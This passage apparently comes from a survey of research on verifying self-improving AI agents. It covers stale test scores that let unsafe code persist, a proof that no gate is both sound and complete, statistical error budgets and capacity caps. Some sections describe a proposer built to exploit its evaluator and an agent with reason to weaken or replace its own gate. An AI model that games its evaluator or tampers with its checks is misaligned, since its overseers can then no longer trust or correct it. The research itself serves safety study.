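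On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, their best agent solved 82.1% of the problems kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for a system with fixed scoring. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its low reasoning setting. The same model and setting solved 68.8% with an ordinary scaffold. The agents still had no control over the known answers or the rule for replacing evaluators.

### Unsafe code that survives a change in the rules

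Relying on old scores can become dangerous when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that must check permissions before they act, and that language models repeatedly edited to make them cheaper to run.

Suppose a program checks whether Ann may publish a document. To save time, an edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the version number on Ann's access token changes. This is safe as long as every change to her permissions also changes the number. Later, a new rule lets managers pass their permissions on to their staff. If Ann's manager then loses permission to publish, so does Ann, but the number on her token stays the same, so the program keeps publishing her documents.

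In 48 runs using selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve, the researchers added new rules of this kind, and tests for them, after eight rounds of editing. In 22 of these runs, the system kept choosing the same unsafe program until the experiment ended, although its archive contained a correct one. The unsafe program still ranked highest because its stored score came from the old tests. When the researchers retested the archived programs and continued the search, all 48 runs chose programs that passed the updated tests. Further tests with new combinations of events still found three of these programs unsafe.

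All 22 failures occurred with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and none with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other models. A proof that the program was safe would not have solved the problem, because it would have relied on the axiom that permissions change only when the version number does, and the new rule made that axiom false.

Up-to-date tests are also not enough if the system has no safe program to switch to. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues started from 42 programs that had already failed, and each language model proposed two replacements per program. Both replacements failed the tests for 6 of the programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and for 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In these cases, a system that kept its current program always went on running unsafe code, while one that returned to the original, correct program was always safe. Fallenstein and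 Soares had given their verifier a harmless default action for the same reason. If the rules have changed, the original program may no longer be safe, so it also has to pass the current tests. If no program passes, the system should pause.

The results also depended on which program the language models edited. The researchers started again from the 42 failed programs, this time with the three weaker models that had produced them. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current version, but only one was when they edited the original.

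These precautions still allowed useful improvements. In the main study, every final program was correct with either full testing from the start or a return to an earlier program that passed the current tests. These programs cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting testing.

The researchers studied narrow tasks, assumed that the tests were correct, and always had a correct program to start from. An agent with a broad goal in the outside world may have no version that anyone knows to be correct, and no test that reliably shows when it has gone wrong.

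## What testing can guarantee where proof is out of reach, 2025 to 2026

Agents built on language models keep a change if it does well on tests, but the tests sometimes let unsafe code through. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, asked whether a better automatic gate could avoid all such mistakes. They define a gate as a program that reads the present agent, p, and a proposed successor, q, and always stops with a verdict of accept or reject. It could be a test suite, a proof checker, or a language model reviewer.

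Every agent also has a true score, which measures what its makers want and may be impossible to compute. A gate is sound if every change it accepts raises the true score, and complete if it accepts every change that raises it. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate is both sound and complete, though either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

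### A successor that defies the verdict

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose that somebody has a sound and complete gate. Now write a successor, q, with these instructions:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
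3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

q needs its own code to follow the first instruction, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement, so it is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as two programs can score differently. For example, q could deliver every parcel if the gate rejects it and none if the gate accepts it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also produces a specific program on which a given gate fails. They regard q as a formal model of a proposer that has learned to exploit its evaluator.

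A searcher that reads the proposer's code also can't guarantee the weaker goal of returning one improvement whenever the proposer offers any. The proposer can offer a program that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. If the searcher chooses the program, it outputs 0 and the choice is bad. If the searcher doesn't choose it, the program outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on offer.

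Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate uses up to ten coin tosses and, for any agents, gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could run the gate on all 1,024 sequences of tosses and accept if the gate accepts on at least half of them. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for a proposer to write q, but q still exists, and the proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.

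The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always stops with a computable answer. That doesn't show that people would make fewer mistakes.

These are worst-case results. An engineer could make the gate reject every candidate that runs the gate's own code. The gate would still be incomplete, because q would then output 1, but losing q would not matter in practice. The theorems don't establish how many useful changes a sound gate has to reject.

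### Time limits and slow decline

Guarantees become possible again if programs have a time limit. Suppose the score counts a success only if it comes within T steps, and the proposer can make at most B proposals, with a time limit for producing each one. A searcher can then run each proposal for T steps and return the first that beats the present agent. The search always stops, and it finds an improvement in this bounded score if the proposals contain one.

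The trick behind q no longer works. To compute its output, q would first have to run the whole search, which includes running q itself for up to T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

Moser and colleagues extended this result to agents that interact with an environment. Their version requires finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of moves and a time limit for each move. The searcher must also be able to compute the probabilities and rewards as exact fractions. It can then work through every possible history, but with ten possible observations at each of 100 moves, there could be 10¹⁰⁰ histories.

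The bounded score can also rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. Suppose the first agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast enough at one task but causes it to fail another.

| Update | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
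| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. None of these agents refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. The gate accepts the decline because it can't distinguish a slow success from a failure. I find this decline more worrying than q, because ordinary pressure to make a program faster could produce it. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the lost successes. They don't establish how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the timing of these checks.

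They say that their proof methods are classical and that their contribution is a precise model of the problem. They also wrote versions of three theorems in Lean 4, a proof assistant like HOL4: the impossibility results for gates and for searchers, and the recovery result under time limits. They did not do this for the results on randomised gates or on the declining chain.

### Why this is not the Löbian obstacle

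The gate theorem and Löb's theorem address different problems, although both use self-reference and both seem to rule out an agent approving its successor. The gate theorem is about a program that must give the right verdict in every case, while Löb's theorem is about a theory that includes the claim that whatever it proves is true.

A gate can fall outside the gate theorem by rejecting some good changes. The Gödel machine does this by accepting only changes that come with a proof, and its gate is sound if its axioms are true.

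Such a gate must still miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every improvement provable in a given theory by generating all the proofs one after another, but no program can list every true improvement. This is because the present agent may score 0 by running forever, and there is no general way to confirm that it never stops by running it.

A parent can't avoid the Löbian obstacle by rejecting some good changes. In the register example, anyone can check a sum and a product, so every case is decidable, but the parent can't approve a successor that reasons in the same theory. More caution wouldn't help, because the parent already rejects the successor out of caution.

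With its stronger axioms, a parent that uses PA+1 can approve a successor that uses PA, but no added axioms would make a proof-checking gate complete.

### When a few tests settle every case

Testing can sometimes provide certainty. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) examines when an agent that learns a rule by asking a teacher can stop asking.

In Lu's example, the agent knows that the rule checks whether the sum of some of the last three binary digits of a number is odd, but it doesn't know which digits. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. One checks whether the sum of the last two digits is odd, and the other uses only the third digit from the end, so they give different answers for the number 1.

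The question about 6 was wasted, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, three answers would have identified the rule for every whole number.

The agent can be certain only because it knows the form of the rule in advance. Without that knowledge, it has to accept some chance of error. Lu proved that no program can always work out a sufficient set of tests from the candidate programs' code, even when there are only two candidates.

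### An error budget for all future changes

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed limiting that chance over an agent's whole life by replacing the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests.

Repeated testing makes mistakes likely. If an agent tries 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, at least one will almost certainly pass. Because of the optimiser's curse, the best of many scores is also likely to be too high. The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore separates proposing a change from confirming it:

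1. The proposer generates candidates by any method and compares them on development data, as often as it likes.
2. The system picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version and the scoring rule.
3. It reserves part of the error budget for this attempt.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh random data and adopts the candidate only if the result is strong enough for the reserved error level.
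5. It records the attempt and never returns the reserved part to the budget, even if the candidate fails.

Suppose the whole error budget is 5%. The system could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a useless change at the first confirmation, 1.25% at the second, 0.625% at the third, and so on. The chance of at least one such mistake is at most the sum of these chances, which never exceeds 5% however long the agent runs. This remains true when later proposals depend on earlier results.

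Halving the share every time soon makes the tests very strict. Among the schedules that Wu and colleagues consider, one gives attempt k a share of

5% / [k × (k + 1)]

which shrinks more slowly and also adds up to 5%. They give a formula for a number of tests that is enough to detect a real improvement. For an improvement of 2 percentage points and a 90% chance of detecting it, the formula gives roughly these numbers:

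| Attempt | Allowed error, halving | Tests, halving | Allowed error, slower schedule | Tests, slower schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 59,000 | 1 in 40 | 59,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,480 | 109,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2.5 × 10³¹ | 502,000 | 1 in 202,000 | 126,000 |

Other tests may need fewer observations, but small improvements are expensive to confirm on any schedule.

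#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is that, with 95% probability, every change the agent ever adopts raises its expected score. This requires each test to stay within its allowed error level, whatever happened in earlier attempts. One way to ensure this is to draw fresh random examples after the system has frozen the candidate. The score and the kind of examples must also stay the same from one change to the next. For example, if a parcel robot moves to another city, its old results may no longer apply.

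The agent must not be able to alter the tests, the data or the record of the budget. Lenat reached a similar conclusion when he protected part of EURISKO's code. The score must also measure what people want, since all five updates in the table of declining agents would have passed a perfect test of the wrong score.

Even then, the guarantee is weaker than the one Schmidhuber proved. It doesn't compare a change with continuing to search for a better one, and it doesn't cover the change's effect on later improvements. It applies only to the average score, so an adopted change could still cause a rare disaster. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will find any improvements.

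#### Trials of the method

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues applied the method to an image-recognition program. They trained three variants. The best did 11.7 points better on development data, so they tested it on 25,000 fresh random draws. Only the new version was right in 3,941 cases, and only the old version in 954, so the system adopted the new one.

They then trained three more variants from the new version. The best gained 0.4 points on development data, but in the fresh comparison it won 401 cases and lost 405, so the system kept the version it had. This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two attempts are too few to show much about the value of the budget. Testing each change at the usual 5% level would have led to the same decisions.

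In one set of simulations, each run proposed 40 changes, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. With the budget, at most 0.2% of runs adopted a change that was not an improvement, compared with 3.4% to 4% when every change faced a separate 5% test. But almost all of the mistakes avoided were adoptions of changes with no effect. When even the best changes were fairly small, the system with the budget adopted 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 with separate tests.

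In another simulation, the agent chose settings for a numerical calculation. An agent that relied on eight quick checks adopted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The lifetime budget reduced this to zero in 2,000 runs, as did separate 5% tests, which used fewer resources. In these trials, most of the protection came from careful confirmation on fresh data, and the budget did little beyond making the agent more cautious. The budget should matter more for an agent that makes thousands of attempts or for which one bad change is very harmful.

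Wu and colleagues also withdrew certification from some reported improvements in image recognition and a moon-landing game, because the recorded bounds didn't support it.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a coding agent around gates with a fixed error budget. The agent can change its scaffold and a small add-on to the language model, but not the model itself. Such gates can only select among behaviours the model already produces, so Sengupta added ways to generate better candidates, such as making several attempts and repairing failures. With these additions, one model solved 28 of 52 SWE-bench Verified problems instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. The choice of model made a bigger difference. The results are only mildly encouraging, because there were so few problems and the benchmark has known faults.

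### Whether a cautious gate must stop accepting changes

A shrinking error allowance might eventually bring improvement to a halt. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studied gates that see only a rough measurement of each change, with safe and unsafe changes overlapping. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n. Scrivens showed that its chance of accepting a safe one is at most

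C × δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose δₙ falls as 1/n² and β is 0.75. The chance of accepting a safe change at step n is then at most C/n^1.5. These chances add up to less than 2.7 × C, so on average the gate accepts fewer than 2.7 × C improvements, however long it runs. Some allowances that fall more slowly avoid this limit, but the gate still accepts very few changes over any realistic period. In Scrivens's example, a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million.

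This limit applies when the measurement never gets better. The gate in Wu and colleagues' design can run more tests at each attempt, as in the table, to keep a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement of a given size. Wu and colleagues proved a similar limit for tests of bounded size, but with at most 512 yes-or-no observations per attempt, their upper limit on the average number of accepted changes has over 150 digits. An agent would run out of money for tests long before it made that many changes.

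Scrivens's alternative is to prove that small changes are safe. If a known safe system has a safety margin m, and moving its weights by a distance of 1 alters its behaviour by at most L, then any move shorter than m / L is safe. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a gate of this kind accepted 35% of safe changes. But the guarantee that it accepts no unsafe changes relied on an estimate of L, and the method can't approve large changes to a design.

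### Losses on tasks the agent could already do

An average score can hide new failures, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a typical edit broke almost as many problems as it fixed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, devised a rule that measures gains and losses separately. (A harness is another name for a scaffold.)

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the rule allows its performance on the other 60% to change by 5 points on average. In the worst case, the whole change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The rule therefore accepts a new scaffold only if its gains on the previously failed tasks raise the overall score by more than 3 points. Solving a tenth of those tasks would raise it by 4 points, for a net gain of at least 1 point. Because real measurements are uncertain, the rule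 also requires a margin for error. The guaranteed gains accumulate over successive steps as long as the chances of error at each step sum to a small total.

The rule stops working for very good agents. If an agent solves 97% of its tasks, fixing every failure would gain 3 points, but the permitted change could lose 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 points, so the rule would reject even a perfect successor. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can allow further improvement if it uses each candidate's measured losses instead of the worst case. Improvement may therefore stop because of how a gate checks changes, even when better agents are available.

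### Agents that become too flexible to learn

A successor can also do well on its tests because it is flexible enough to fit almost any results. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when self-modification destroys an agent's ability to generalise from examples to new cases.

In their example, an agent sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, such as 3x² − x − 1. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points, even labels set by coin tosses. With such labels, the agent could improve its results with each increase in degree until it had a perfect score on its 20 examples, yet still do no better than chance on new ones.

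The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't answer yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one. Polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1.

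Wang and colleagues group every rule that the agent could reach by modifying itself into one family. Using classical learning theory, they prove that the agent can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this family has finite VC dimension.

Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. Suppose every version contains exactly one fixed rule. One rule can't label even a single point both ways, so each version has a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent can use its data to choose among all possible rules, it can still fit any labeling of that data.

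#### A cap on what the agent can become

Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions. Every new version must stay within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K, and its error on validation data must fall by at least

2ε + τ

Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the improvement the makers want to guarantee. If ε is 2 points and τ is 1 point, the measured error must fall by 5 points. The old version's true error may be 2 points lower than measured and the new one's 2 points higher, which leaves a true improvement of at least 1 point.

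The agent can use the same validation data for any number of attempts, provided its makers chose the family and the thresholds before seeing the data. The Statistical Gödel Machine, by contrast, uses part of its budget at every attempt. Here ε has to cover, from the start, every rule the agent might reach. It is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples, so an agent with four times the capacity needs about four times as many examples for the same precision. The number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can accept at most 20 improvements of 1 percentage point.

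The makers of a coding agent could cap the length of its scaffold. There are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs of at most L bits, so their VC dimension can't exceed L. But a 100-kilobyte scaffold has 800,000 bits. To measure every program up to that length to within 2 points, the standard bound would require hundreds of millions of test problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. The resulting guarantee is valid but far too loose to be useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding better measures of capacity is an open problem, especially for agents that change several parts at once.

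Their theorem also covers the worst possible source of data, and real data are usually easier to learn from. They acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such bounds predict. A growing agent may therefore keep learning well, but without this guarantee. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, but an agent that acts in the world can change the data it sees next.

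The gate works only if the agent can't weaken it, and an agent that benefits from accepting changes has a reason to try. The makers can prevent the agent from changing the gate. If the agent can change it, Wang and colleagues require every change to the gate to preserve the cap, so something has to check those changes too. They don't claim to have solved this regress. An agent that may replace its own gate has to judge whether the new gate will be as reliable as the old one, which is the question tiling agents face.
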